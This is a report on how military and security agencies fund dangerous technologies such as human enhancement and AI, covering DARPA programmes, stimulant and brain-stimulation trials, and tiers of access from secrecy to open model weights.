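# Military and security funding of dangerous technologies, and whether controlled access is better than open release

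## What military funding, controlled access and open release mean

Security agencies (armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and the research bodies they run) have long funded research whose results can cause serious, large-scale harm, such as nuclear weapons. They now also fund artificial intelligence (AI) and human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or biological change to raise a healthy person's physical or mental performance. Such research can produce a dangerous capability, which is something a technology lets its user do that could cause serious, large-scale harm, such as breaking into many computer systems or making a pathogen more transmissible. Governments, companies and scientists disagree about who should get a dangerous capability first, who should test it, and whether anyone should keep it from the public.

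On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary arrangement in which AI developers can give the US government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

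A government preview like this one appeals to people who reason, roughly, that security agencies will have dangerous technologies first because they fund them, and so should test them and control who else gets them.

Each step in this argument needs its own support. Paying for research does not guarantee possession of the result, because universities publish, contractors sell to other customers and scientists change jobs. Researchers can also develop a capability without military money. The executive order fits poorly with the idea that funding brings possession, since the government is asking private companies for early access to models those companies hold.

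It is an even bigger step from having a capability to being the right body to control it. An agency that gets a capability first might test it badly or keep the results secret. Testing is also a separate job from control, just as a laboratory that crash-tests cars does not decide who may drive. So one could accept an intelligence service testing new capabilities before others do and still want another body to decide who gets access. If security agencies had the best experts on attack and defence, that would be a reason to let them test, regardless of who funded the research.

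### How military research money works

The United States publishes the most detailed accounts. Its Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, funds research from a budget for "research, development, test and evaluation". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists eight codes within this budget. The department calls the first three science and technology: basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3). The others are for prototypes (6.4), the engineering of particular systems (6.5), management (6.6), upgrades to equipment already in service or approved for full production (6.7), and software (6.8), which is a small category.

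People on both sides of this dispute use "research" to mean different things, so the legal definitions are useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) reproduces those of the White House budget office. Basic research seeks knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, without a specific application in mind. It includes studying how plant genomes change, but not optimising the genome of one crop. Applied research is original investigation with a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process.

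Most of the Pentagon's research and development money goes to the later stages of that sequence. In fiscal year 2025, science and technology took $18.9 billion, or 13%, while upgrades to existing systems took $51.8 billion, or 37%. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows a request for $343.7 billion in fiscal 2027, up from $210.4 billion the year before, but with basic research falling from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion.

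The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) works differently from the rest of the department. Gallo (2018), in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, says it was established in 1958 and that its job is to catalyse technologies that keep the US military technically superior. Its small staff of about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them programme managers, oversees some 250 programmes. Its $4.4 billion in funding in fiscal 2024 was about 4% of federal defence research money. A Congressional Research Service summary carried by the bookseller Menrva Books describes the "DARPA model" as a flat organisation whose managers serve limited terms and have the trust and autonomy to take risks on new ideas.

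A programme begins with one of those managers, typically a scientist or engineer who has come from a university or company for a few years. The manager writes a case explaining the aim, how it is pursued today, what is new, what the work will cost and how to tell whether it is succeeding. If DARPA's leaders approve, the agency publishes a call for proposals that describes the problem and often sets numerical targets, but leaves the method to the applicants. Teams from universities, firms and government laboratories bid, and DARPA commonly funds several rivals at once. The work runs in phases. At the end of each phase, the manager compares results with milestones and can drop a team, move its money or stop the programme. A programme that succeeds still needs a "transition", in which a military service, another agency or a company takes over the result and pays for the next stage.

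A funder can also cancel a programme for reasons unrelated to its milestones. In *DARPA on Your Mind*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno (2004) recounts the end of LifeLog, a planned database of everything a person wrote, saw, heard and said. DARPA cancelled it after a civil-liberties outcry, which was possible because the agency had disclosed the project.

The legal form of the payment affects who ends up with the result. In US law, an agency uses a procurement contract to buy something for the government's own use, and a grant to support work that serves a public purpose. A grant holder must provide reports and accounts but largely decides how to do the work, while a contractor must deliver agreed items, such as a device, code or test data, and the contract sets the government's rights in them. DARPA can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules,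 which help it reach firms that avoid defence contracting. Even a contractor can usually keep ownership of its inventions while the government receives a licence to use them, so military funding often doesn't give the government the right to stop others from using the technology.

Some military research is also classified, so only people with a security clearance can see it. The Department of War's accounts for fiscal 2025 put $35.3 billion of $143.3 billion, about a quarter, under "classified programs", so any public count of military spending on a single field omits an unknown amount. A 1985 presidential directive made it US policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification where national security requires control. Contracts for more applied work often add publication review, which requires researchers to get the agency's approval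 before they release results, so a laboratory may be free to publish its basic findings but need permission to describe its prototype.

### The size of the defence share

Defence receives about half of US government research money. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) puts it at $105.7 billion of $199.3 billion in fiscal 2024, or 53.0%, with a preliminary 51.3% for 2025. The share was 84.9% in 1955 and 69.3% at the Reagan-era peak in 1986, and it has stayed between 45% and 70% since 1963. For 2026 the White House proposed a budget that would have raised it to 60.8%, mainly by cutting civilian science. Congress rejected much of this plan. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress gave each of the five largest research agencies more than the president had requested, including $19.6 billion more for the National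 Institutes of Health.

These percentages use a narrower definition of research and development than the Pentagon's. The statisticians counted $96.7 billion of the department's $148.1 billion research and testing budget in 2024, leaving out upgrades to existing systems and the software code. Dividing the Pentagon's total by the statisticians' total therefore gives a share that is too high.

Outside the United States, the military's share of government research and development spending is much lower. The Office for National Statistics' *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence accounted for £3.1 billion of £20.4 billion in 2024, about 15%. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Government R&D expenditure grows as the balance shifts*, which excludes contributions to the EU budget, shows the ministry's share rising from 8.3%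 in 2019 to 16% in 2024. Across the European Union, the military share was 4.2% in 2022, up from 2.6% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Business Standard. It has probably risen since, because OECD (2026) reported 11.5% growth in EU defence research budgets. The same report put growth in Japan's at 17.9%.

### Three tests of whether funding drives a field

Much of this money goes to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, or can be used both to protect and to harm. Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*, the text of a parliamentary briefing, gives drones and satellite positioning as examples.

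A scholar of international relations, writing in The Conversation, objects that the term "dual-use" implies a false history, in which a peaceful science later falls into military hands. Neuroscience developed after the Second World War in civilian universities and military institutes at the same time, with military funding in both. Helpful and harmful uses are also hard to separate. The brain-machine interface that moves a veteran's artificial limb can also steer a drone, and treating a soldier's brain injury may return that soldier to combat. The objection works well against the story of peaceful origins, but less well against "dual-use" as a description of what a technology can do, which is the only sense in which this report uses the term.

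When the two purposes are this tangled, there are at least three ways to check whether military money *drives* a field, and they can give different answers.

One test is the military's share of research money, but that share depends on the total it is measured against. The US defence department accounted for 53% of federal research money in 2024 but only about 6% of federal basic research money, $2.8 billion of $44.9 billion. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that the department supplied 46% of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences, and 58% in electrical and communications engineering. Including private spending changes the share again, because companies accounted for 73% of all research and development across OECD member countries in 2024. A fair test has to measure the share within a particular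 field and stage of work.

Military funding can also mean military direction of research. A funder with a small share can still decide which questions people work on, and a DARPA call with numerical targets does this directly. The evidence is in the calls, the milestones, and the records of projects that lost their funding for missing them. Proposals can mislead, because researchers are good at describing what they already wanted to do in the funder's language. A laboratory that writes "warfighter" in its proposal and then carries on with its old experiments has taken military money without taking military direction. The article in The Conversation points to a different loss, the research that nobody did because military priorities drew the money and praise elsewhere.

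What would have happened without the military money is the hardest thing to check. The Congressional Research Service credits DARPA-funded research with important contributions to stealth, precision-guided missiles and the internet. That is a weaker claim than saying these technologies would not exist without it, and the difference matters a great deal in a field that companies or health agencies were ready to fund. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue in *Innovation Lightbulb* that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, especially in basic research. Even if they are right, a civilian agency could have provided the public money. Useful evidence would include a similar field in which the military took no part, a rival group that reached the same result with civilian funding, or a programme whose cancellation showed whether the work could continue without it.

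Of the three, the counterfactual bears most directly on the argument for agency control. If a capability would have appeared at about the same time without military funding, the funding gave the agency at most early access to something others would soon have had.

### From secret to public

Controlled access means letting only chosen people or organisations use a capability, under enforced conditions. Open release means publishing a method, result or model so that anyone can use, study and change it. Several intermediate steps lie between total secrecy and full publication, and "access" can refer to three different permissions.

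Using a capability means getting results from it, such as by sending requests to an AI model or swallowing a stimulant. Testing it means finding out what it can do and how it fails, which takes more than ordinary use. A tester who can reach an AI model only through its safety filters measures the model and the filters together, and if the tester may not publish, nobody else learns the results. Being able to copy a capability means having what is needed to reproduce it, which is the recipe and a competent chemist for a drug, and the weights (the learned parameters) for an AI model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

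| Step | Who can use it | Who can test it | Who can copy it | Who may hold the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | A small cleared or trusted team | The same team | The same team | The head of the programme, in an agency or a company |
| Government only | Approved officials and contractors | Government laboratories | The maker, and any agency with its own copy | An agency, or a developer that serves only the state |
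| Vetted partners | Chosen firms, hospitals or laboratories | Partners whose terms permit it | Usually the maker alone | A developer, an agency or a civilian regulator, alone or jointly |
| Filtered public service | Anyone who accepts the terms, within the filters | Anyone, through the filters; a few chosen testers without them | The maker alone | The developer, within any rules a regulator sets |
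| Open weights or full publication | Anyone with the equipment | Anyone with the equipment | Anyone | Nobody, after release |

One technology can be available at several of these levels at once. A company may offer the public a filtered model while giving hospitals or banks a less restricted version for defending their networks. Executive Order 14409 refers to "access" for the government but doesn't specify whether that means use, testing or a copy. The difference matters because a developer can switch off an account but cannot easily take back a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

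The two fields also differ in how easily a technology can be copied. Model weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing, although running a large model still takes expensive hardware. The published design of a brain implant is of little use without a factory, a surgeon and a willing patient. A training routine or a dosing schedule for a common drug is much easier to reproduce, and in that respect is closer to model weights. Open release is therefore a more drastic step for some technologies than for others, even when the publication looks the same.

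Access arrangements differ in who makes the decisions as well as in how many people have access. A security agency, a private developer or a civilian regulator working under published rules could each run the vetted-partner step with the same list of partners, but they would answer to different people if something went wrong. Whoever decides on open release, the last step, makes that choice for everyone, and their successors cannot reverse it.

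## How far military money drives human enhancement research

Armed forces fund a small share of brain research, but probably a large share of the work on improving healthy people's performance. That work has had modest results. Modafinil, the drug with the best evidence, came from civilian medicine, and DARPA's most ambitious programmes have mostly produced treatments for patients and experiments in animals.

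### The military share of neuroscience money

The most detailed public figures are American and date from fiscal 2011. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, report that DARPA received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience that year, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force together had another $113 million. Kosal and Huang (2015), in *Security implications and governance of cognitive neuroscience*, give the same amounts and list the projects they covered, some of which have little to do with the brain.

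| Agency | Fiscal 2011 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $240 million | Neural devices and prosthetics, but also cognitive computing and machine intelligence |
| Army | $55 million | Soldiers' cognitive performance and treatment of brain injury, but also robotics |
| Navy | $34 million | Human performance, training and education |
| Air Force | $24 million | Models of decision-making and performance in extreme environments |

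The total of $353 million therefore overstates military neuroscience. Much of it also comes from budget requests, not actual spending. Kosal and Huang count about $134 million in DARPA projects related to neuroscience for 2009, which is probably closer to what most people would call neuroscience.

For civilian funding, they cite more than $1.9 billion for brain research at two institutes of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The $353 million in military funding is about 16% of the combined total. But other NIH institutes fund brain research too, and NIH counted above $5 billion a year in neuroscience spending at the time, which lowers the military share to 6 or 7%. Excluding the computing projects from the military figure would lower it further.

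By contrast, the Pentagon was the biggest first-year funder of the BRAIN Initiative, a research programme that President Obama announced in 2013. The science writer John Horgan objected to this in Scientific American's *Why You Should Care about Pentagon Funding of Obama's BRAIN Initiative*. DARPA put in $50 million, the NIH $40 million and the National Science Foundation $20 million, so the military share was 45%. (Kosal and Huang say DARPA put in more than half, perhaps because they start from the $100 million that Obama announced.) But this is only one initiative, and by 2023 the NIH was spending $680 million a year on it.

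DARPA's entire biology office, which also works on infectious disease and synthetic organisms, had a budget of $288 million in 2015, according to Scientific American's *Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons*. The office's deputy director said this was 1% of the NIH's budget.

These shares cover all brain research, most of which aims to understand the brain or treat illness. Civilian health agencies seldom pay to improve people who are already well, so the military share of enhancement research must be higher. It is hard to know how much higher, because different people can classify the same brain implant experiment as treatment or enhancement.

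### Drugs for soldiers who cannot sleep

In the early 2000s DARPA wanted soldiers who could stay alert for days without rest. DARPA's *Preventing Sleep Deprivation* gives the reasons: a pilot may have to fly for 30 hours, a special forces rescue can take 48 to 72 hours, and ground troops may fight for weeks on three hours' sleep a night. In DARPA's *Enhancing Human Performance*, an official introduced the Continuous Assisted Performance programme by asking whether science could remove the need for sleep for up to a week, with no loss of judgement or focus.

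Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks to create supersoldiers* (2003) put that programme's cost at $20 million. DARPA's funding list for 2005 shows further awards under the sleep-deprivation heading, including $2.1 million to the University of Wisconsin and $1.52 million to Northwestern University. DARPA also approached the neuropsychologist Yaakov Stern with the idea of a sleepless soldier, according to Columbia University's *Engineering the Sleepless Soldier*, which is a clear case of a funder choosing the research question.

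US pilots already took amphetamines on long missions. John Carney, who ran Continuous Assisted Performance, told BioWorld Today that such stimulants briefly raise alertness without changing how the brain processes information. He wanted a pill that would counteract what sleep loss does to the brain.

One candidate was CX717, a drug from Cortex Pharmaceuticals that strengthens the response of AMPA receptors, which carry much of the fast signalling between brain cells. Porrino, Daunais and colleagues (2005), in *Facilitation of Task Performance and Removal of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation*, tested it on rhesus monkeys. According to the journal's summary, *Clocking in Pillow Time without the Pillow* (2005), the researchers kept the animals awake for 30 to 36 hours with music, videos and company. The sleep-deprived monkeys did better on their tasks with the drug than without it.

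The results in people were much weaker. Sixteen healthy men each took three doses of CX717 and a placebo on separate occasions, staying awake for 27 hours each time. The company announced that the drug had improved their performance, according to FDAnews' *Cortex Reports Positive Effects of CX717 in Human Sleep Deprivation Study*. The published study, however, *Acute sleep deprivation* (Boyle, Stanley and colleagues, 2011), found no consistent improvement at any dose in the analyses planned in advance. An exploratory analysis showed better attention at the highest dose, 1,000 milligrams, but running extra analyses increases the chance of finding an effect by luck.

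DARPA then sponsored a second trial, which the company hoped would confirm the first, according to DefenceTalk's *DARPA to Sponsor Evaluation of the Ampakine CX717*. This time 48 volunteers worked four simulated night shifts in a row, with four hours in bed each day. Twelve people took a placebo before each shift, and three other groups of twelve took 200, 400 or 1,000 milligrams of the drug. Everyone's performance and alertness got worse over the four nights, and *Ampakine (CX717) effects on performance and alertness during simulated night shift work* (2007) reports that no dose reversed the decline. With twelve people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but it was less likely to miss one as large as DARPA had in mind. In both trials the drug also reduced deep sleep afterwards, which is a drawback for people who are already short of sleep.

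Modafinil has done much better. *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues, 2022) tested 32 members of the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. Each person took 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine and a placebo on separate nights, after about 17 hours awake. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which one was given on which night. Both drugs beat the placebo on five of six measures of vigilance and sleepiness, and after eight hours modafinil was still beating caffeine on a reaction-time test and on how sleepy people felt.

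An older US Air Force experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Ten pilots of the F-117 stealth aircraft flew a simulator during 37 hours awake. With three 100-milligram doses of modafinil, they kept their accuracy within roughly 15 to 30% of its rested level. Without the drug, it fell by as much as 60 to 100%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers knew who had taken what and did not assign pilots at random. In a 2025 trial, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, eleven student pilots were also more alert on modafinil at 2 and 4 in the morning. In *Subjective effects of modafinil in military fighter pilots during deployment* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2022), pilots reported a benefit on 95% of the flights for which they took the drug, although pilots who know they have taken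 a stimulant may expect to feel better.

The air forces of Singapore, the United States, India and France have approved modafinil against fatigue. The drug restores some of the performance that tired people have lost, but it seems to do little for people who have slept normally, according to the review *Fatigue in Aviation*. There is not much evidence that it improves a rested person's best performance. It may also be no better than the older amphetamines. Tennison and Moreno cite a 2008 report for the US Army in which modafinil and amphetamines worked about equally well on long missions.

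DARPA also tried to reduce soldiers' need for food, as it had with sleep. Its Metabolic Dominance programme, later called Peak Soldier Performance, sought peak performance 24 hours a day for three to five days without the need for calories, according to the call for proposals in SAM Daily (2004). *DARPA Goal* (2004) lists some of the ideas, including nutrient cocktails, cooling the body, and speeding up the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The best-known product is a ketone drink that scientists at Oxford and the NIH developed partly with DARPA's money. Companies now sell it to endurance athletes. The drink itself supplies calories, so it falls short of the programme's goal of removing the need for them.

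DARPA has since returned to sleep research with a smaller ambition. In 2025 it announced RESTORE, a project that aims to control sleep stages so that people can think well on three hours of sleep a day, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers eye project to keep sleep-deprived warfighters alert*. In another call, *Engineering Sleep for Cognitive Performance*, DARPA specifies the method as well as the goal. It asks for a wearable device that monitors sleep and adjusts it with sensory stimulation such as sound, will not consider any other approach, and wants a working prototype by the sixth month.

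### Memory, learning and brain interfaces

DARPA's brain programmes began mostly as medical research. Munyon (2018), in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*, calls the Pentagon a significant funder of brain-computer interfaces. The paper says the Pentagon has focused mainly on restoring function to the wounded, but has also been interested in making healthy troops more effective.

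Restoring Active Memory, which DARPA launched in 2013, was a medical program. It aimed to develop a device that would help soldiers with brain injuries form memories again. In 2014 the agency awarded up to $22.5 million to a team led by the University of Pennsylvania and up to $15 million to one led by the University of California, Los Angeles.

*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) reports the Pennsylvania team's best-known experiment. The 25 patients already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their epilepsy. They studied lists of twelve nouns, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many words as they could. The researchers used data from at least three such sessions to train a statistical model for each patient, which estimated from brain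 activity the chance that the patient would remember the word on the screen. In later sessions, the system delivered half a second of current whenever that chance was below one half. The stimulation is called "closed-loop" because the brain's own activity triggers it.

Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the odds of recalling a word by a factor of 1.18, and the chance of recall by 15% in relative terms, compared with similar words without stimulation. These patients remembered about 26% of words in the sessions without stimulation, so a gain of that size means roughly four more words recalled per hundred shown with stimulation. Stimulation elsewhere gave no benefit, and if anything made recall slightly worse.

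This effect on people is real but small, and the statistical evidence was not strong (a p-value of 0.04). The model was also a mediocre predictor of what a patient would remember, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later work has made the finding more believable but narrower. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that memory improved when the electrode lay near white matter, the long fibres that connect brain regions. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory*, an analysis from 2026, again reports better recall with closed-loop stimulation in the same region on the left side. But everyone in these experiments was a neurosurgical patient, so it is unclear whether the method would help a soldier with a head injury. It is even less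 clear whether it would help someone with a good memory, and testing that would require brain surgery.

Two later programmes aimed directly at healthy people. One of them, Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, began funding teams in 2017. It tried to speed up learning by stimulating nerves in the body, such as the vagus nerve, so that the brain releases chemicals that make its connections easier to change. DARPA hoped trainees would learn languages, marksmanship or intelligence analysis at least 30% faster. In 2020, DARPA-funded researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and the University of California, San Francisco, reported that mild stimulation through the ear helped English speakers learn to tell Mandarin tones apart, but only when the researchers paired it with the easier tones. This laboratory result is encouraging but falls far short of showing that stimulation can train a linguist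 or an analyst 30% faster.

The Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, was more ambitious. DARPA wanted able-bodied service members to control drones or computer defences through a brain interface that needs no operation. It asked for devices that could read from and write to sixteen separate points within sixteen cubic millimetres of brain tissue, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. The skull blurs electrical signals and scatters light, so the six teams that DARPA chose in 2019 tried ultrasound, magnetic fields and tiny particles that would travel to the brain and relay its signals. Rice University's team, which could receive up to $18 million, later used magnetic fields to trigger wing movements in genetically modified fruit flies within a second, but a fly's brain is much easier to reach than a human's. Both programmes have passed their planned end dates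 and, as far as the public record shows, neither has given the armed forces a device that enhances healthy troops.

### What would have happened without the money

Military funders clearly steer the projects they pay for. Scientific American reports that DARPA gave up on RealNose, an artificial version of a dog's nose for detecting chemicals, after three years because its proteins were unstable at room temperature. Grant holders who come across an interesting scientific question cannot use DARPA's money to pursue it.

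It is less clear whether the field would look very different without the military, and drug research probably would not. The armed forces tested modafinil and CX717, but others developed both drugs. US regulators approved modafinil for narcolepsy in 1998, and yearly sales passed $1 billion around 2010, almost all from civilian patients. Cortex was developing CX717 before DARPA paid for the night-shift trial, and the trial report listed Alzheimer's disease and attention deficit disorder as other possible uses.

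The role of military money is harder to judge for brain implants, because companies can now raise large sums from private investors. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, raised $650 million in 2025, over twice the yearly budget of DARPA's biology office a decade earlier. But these investors arrived after decades of publicly funded research, some of it military, and at least one of Neuralink's rivals, Paradromics, won a DARPA contract worth up to $18 million in 2017. Today's private investment is therefore weak evidence of who would have funded the work in 2005.

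The best example of military money making a difference may be the prosthetic arm that DARPA developed with the company DEKA. The arm picks up electrical signals in the stump and turns them into hand movements. US regulators approved it in 2014. Few people lose an arm, so companies had little profit motive to spend heavily on developing a prosthetic. But the arm is a treatment rather than an enhancement, so it is weak evidence that the military controls human enhancement research.

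DARPA also moves faster than its civilian counterparts. While the NIH spent months writing a ten-year plan for its part of the BRAIN Initiative, DARPA put more than $50 million into a few five-year programmes. So the military probably made some research happen sooner and directed it towards working devices. It gained little exclusive control over the results. The deputy director of DARPA's biology office told Scientific American that the agency classifies very few of its projects and that researchers are almost always free to publish.

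### Plans and limits in other countries

Other governments have published more about their intentions than about their spending. In 2021 the British defence ministry's think tank and the German armed forces' planning office issued a joint study of human augmentation, which they defined as using science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. They treated the soldier as a platform that a military could upgrade, like a vehicle or an aircraft, and covered technologies from exoskeletons and wearable sensors to gene editing and brain interfaces. They also argued that defence ministries cannot wait for the ethical debate to finish before getting involved. But the study is a foresight exercise, and it doesn't show that either country has a programme to implant devices in healthy soldiers.

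France has gone further in setting limits. In December 2020, its defence ethics committee issued an opinion on the "augmented soldier" that permits research on augmentation so that the country does not fall behind. The committee ruled out changes that would weaken a soldier's free will or control over the use of force, or make it hard to return to civilian life, and it rejected genetic modification for eugenic ends. The defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France had no plans for invasive augmentation, and compared the policy to accepting Iron Man's armour while refusing Spider-Man's mutation. These limits do not rule out drugs, and the French air force is among those that have approved modafinil.

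The claims about China are the most dramatic and have the least evidence behind them. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had run tests on its own soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced capabilities. He published no evidence, and the Chinese government dismissed the article. A year later the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work on "purported brain-control weaponry". The department's claim about the institutes' work is still an allegation.

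Chinese military officers have written at length about biotechnology and brain science as future areas of competition, and scientists at China's military universities publish research on brain-computer interfaces. In 2025 seven government bodies issued a plan to build an internationally competitive brain-interface industry by 2030, with a strong emphasis on medical and industrial uses. This public evidence doesn't show that China has enhanced soldiers, but it doesn't rule it out either, since a secret programme would not appear in journals. Western officials who cite China as a reason to hurry are relying on the possibility that such a programme exists.

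### Whether scientists should take the money

Geoffrey Ling, who ran DARPA's biology office in 2015, used a version of that argument to justify racing ahead. He told Scientific American that if these technologies are inevitable, DARPA has a duty to invent them first. Scientists who dislike the prospect can refuse to work for the agency, but they disagree about whether refusing would do any good.

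Tennison and Moreno accept that military neuroscience raises serious ethical problems, including whether soldiers can refuse an enhancement. But they argue that cutting the ties between universities and the armed forces may only drive the research underground. Outsiders can currently read about much of it. James Giordano, a neuroethicist who advised one of DARPA's implant programmes, says the agency's projects get continuing ethical advice, whereas most civilian projects get an ethics review only at the beginning or end.

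The strength of this argument depends on the research. The Pennsylvania researchers needed patients with electrodes in their brains for their memory experiment, and found them at six civilian medical centres. If those hospitals had refused, the Pentagon would probably have struggled to do the same work in secret. Armed forces can more easily test drugs themselves, because they have their own doctors and plenty of healthy volunteers. The Dutch air force, for example, ran its modafinil trial at its own medical centre. It also published the results, so research inside the military is not always secret.

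Critics worry more about scientists accepting military money. Horgan complained in Scientific American that neuroscientists were pursuing it more eagerly while the Pentagon was becoming less open about its motives. Ten years before the BRAIN Initiative, a DARPA manager had told him openly that the agency was interested in using electrodes to enhance soldiers' performance. By 2013 officials were talking mainly about treating the injured. Critics fear that a rich funder with military goals will gradually change what a field studies, even if each project looks harmless.

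DARPA's rules make this a reasonable fear, but two leaders of a DARPA project on implants for mental illness said that the agency's oversight had helped them focus. Edward Hammond, a biology-policy consultant and a critic of the agency, thinks DARPA is good at finding people who are already working on its questions for their own reasons. If he is right, the money changes the research less than critics fear, though the military still benefits. Outsiders cannot easily test this, because DARPA does not publish its grants as civilian agencies do, or study whether its managers pick the best teams. The economist Pierre Azoulay complained that DARPA's idea of evaluation is to cite its role in creating the internet.

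Kosal and Huang's survey is the best evidence on what neuroscientists think of military funding. In 2009 they wrote to 1,990 cognitive neuroscientists at American universities and got 209 usable replies. About 35% of respondents had received money from the Department of Defense. About 77% would accept it for defensive research, such as better treatment for post-traumatic stress, while 53% would refuse it for offensive research. Only 1% thought the department should be the field's main funder. The response rate was about 11%, and the people who replied may well have had stronger views than those who didn't. The answers are also now seventeen years old.

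The distinction between defence and offence is also hard to apply to dual-use research. Only 18% of respondents said their work was directly related to developing military technology, about half the proportion who had taken military money. Some recipients may have used the money to pursue their own questions, as Hammond's remark suggests. Others may not have thought much about how their results could be used: 39% of respondents saw no dual-use potential in their colleagues' research either, and almost nine in ten had never considered the security implications of a paper before submitting it.

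## How far military money drives artificial intelligence

Military money did more to develop artificial intelligence than to develop human enhancement, but most of its influence on AI came before 1990. From the early 1960s ARPA, the agency that later became DARPA, paid for much of the AI research in American universities. Private companies now pay for the most capable models, and the Pentagon buys access to them.

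### From university laboratories to driverless cars

Before ARPA funded the field, the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, and the US Navy supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a precursor of today's neural networks. ARPA then made the field much larger. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group, and it also supported laboratories at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). SRI researchers built Shakey, a robot that planned its own way around rooms full of obstacles, and devised for it the A* search method, which navigation software and video games still use.

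ARPA supplied a large share of the money for AI research, but its managers mostly picked strong groups and let them choose their own problems. That changed after 1969, when Congress required military research to have a direct link to a military function, and the agency cut its support for open-ended AI work.

In Britain, a civilian research council paid for much of the AI research, and funding shrank after the mathematician James Lighthill attacked the field in a 1973 report. This rough comparison suggests that American laboratories would probably have been fewer and smaller if they had relied on civilian money instead of ARPA.

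In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers. Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years. This time DARPA set the direction. It wanted a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy, and expected work on these machines to advance the basic science. The vehicle followed a road at walking pace in 1985 and later went faster, but it had trouble with shadows and changing light. A new manager cut the AI work sharply in 1987, and DARPA dropped the vehicle soon afterwards.

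DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative produced some useful results, including faster parallel computers and a logistics planner that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's leaders claimed that the planner alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years, though they had an interest in saying so. Neither the initiative nor Japan's civilian Fifth Generation project produced machine intelligence. More money, military or civilian, could not make up for slow computers and methods that did not work.

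DARPA's vehicle also had a rival. In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself at up to 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway, and European governments and carmakers then backed similar work through a civilian programme called Prometheus. Dickmanns worked at the German armed forces' university, so the European work wasn't entirely separate from the military, but it suggests that research on driverless vehicles would have gone ahead without DARPA.

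DARPA had more success with prizes. Congress wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to run without crews by 2015, and in 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a 142-mile desert course. The best entry covered just over 7 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's team won $2 million. A third contest, in 2007, added traffic and junctions.

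Most of the teams in these Grand Challenges found their own sponsors. DARPA brought the researchers together and probably sped up the work by some years, but it did not end up controlling the technology. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project that became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in several American cities. The Army missed its 2015 target by a wide margin.

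The advance behind today's AI came mostly from civilian-funded research and private companies. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips designed for video games. Canadian civilian funders had supported this line of research for years when few others were interested. Google bought the researchers' company in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models. Companies had the data, the computers and a commercial reason to pay for the work. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

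Many people in these companies trained in departments that DARPA helped build, so military money contributed indirectly. The claim that deep learning would have stalled without that money is much harder to defend.

### What the Pentagon spends now

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 900 times that much capital spending for 2026, or about $725 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

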